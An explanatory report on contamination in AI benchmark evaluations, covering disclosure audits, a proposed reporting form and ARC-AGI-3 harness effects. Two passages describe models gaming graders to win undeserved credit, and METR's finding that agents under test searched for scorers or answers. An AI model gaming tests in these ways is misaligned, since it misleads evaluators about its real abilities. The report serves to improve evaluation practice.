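Readers can judge how well a developer kept a test separate from training only if the developer explains how it was done. Some standards for reporting evaluations barely address this. Angulo and colleagues compared several, including STREAM, which covers how an evaluator ran a test and how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities. They judged that STREAM doesn't cover contamination.

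For tests of agents, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, usefully distinguishes solution contamination, a kind of acquired contamination, from grader gaming, in which a model gets the scoring program to accept an answer that doesn't deserve credit. Cutting off internet access may keep a model from finding answers, but it does little to prevent grader gaming. Preventing that requires a better scoring program.

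Angulo and colleagues also checked what 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports disclosed. In each document, they looked at the first capability score in the main text.

| Type of contamination | Stated in full | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% |

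The last row covers only the 21 documents about tests in which a model could have obtained answers while it ran. System cards, in which developers describe their own new models, disclosed the least, and benchmark papers generally disclosed the most. One reason is that a system card may cover dozens of tests and have little room for the details of each. The audit looked only at the first score in each document, so it could have missed better disclosure later on. Even so, a reader of a typical system card can't tell whether the developer kept the test apart from training.

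Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. For each type of contamination, the evaluator states whether she controlled it, didn't control it, or doesn't know. If she doesn't know, she says whether nobody could have checked, she didn't check, or the information is confidential. For a private genetics test based on published case reports, for example, she could claim to have controlled direct contamination but not derivative contamination.

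METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had sometimes looked for scorers or answers. Under the form, telling the model not to look for answers therefore doesn't count as a safeguard. An evaluator who claims to have controlled acquired contamination must have isolated the test, read the transcripts and monitored the boundary of the test environment. But evaluators fill in the form themselves, so they can still make a false claim, even though a missing one would be obvious.

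### Published results as feedback

Developers can learn from published results even if the test questions never leak. ARC Prize tells developers that its tests are not meant for improving their models step by step, but it also publishes analyses of how models fail, which developers read.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5 prompted the company to examine attempts by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI blamed much of the model's confusion on harness settings, including one that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move.

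ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's features for preserving reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores on the semi-private games as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. When the benchmark came out six months earlier, the best score was 0.5%.

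OpenAI could have made this change without seeing any of the hidden games. A model that remembers its reasoning should also do better at other long tasks, so the change may be a real improvement that OpenAI found using the benchmark. As a partial check, OpenAI points to a user's demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in a commercial game released after its knowledge cutoff. One success is weak evidence, but ARC Prize's analysis did not cover that game.

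The second condition also makes the result harder to audit. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that Astra preserves between moves, so it can't use that reasoning to check whether the model worked out a game's rules or recalled something similar from training. ARC Prize can read Astra's notes from the Standard harness, which show the model working out rules and planning moves, but those notes come from the lower-scoring runs.
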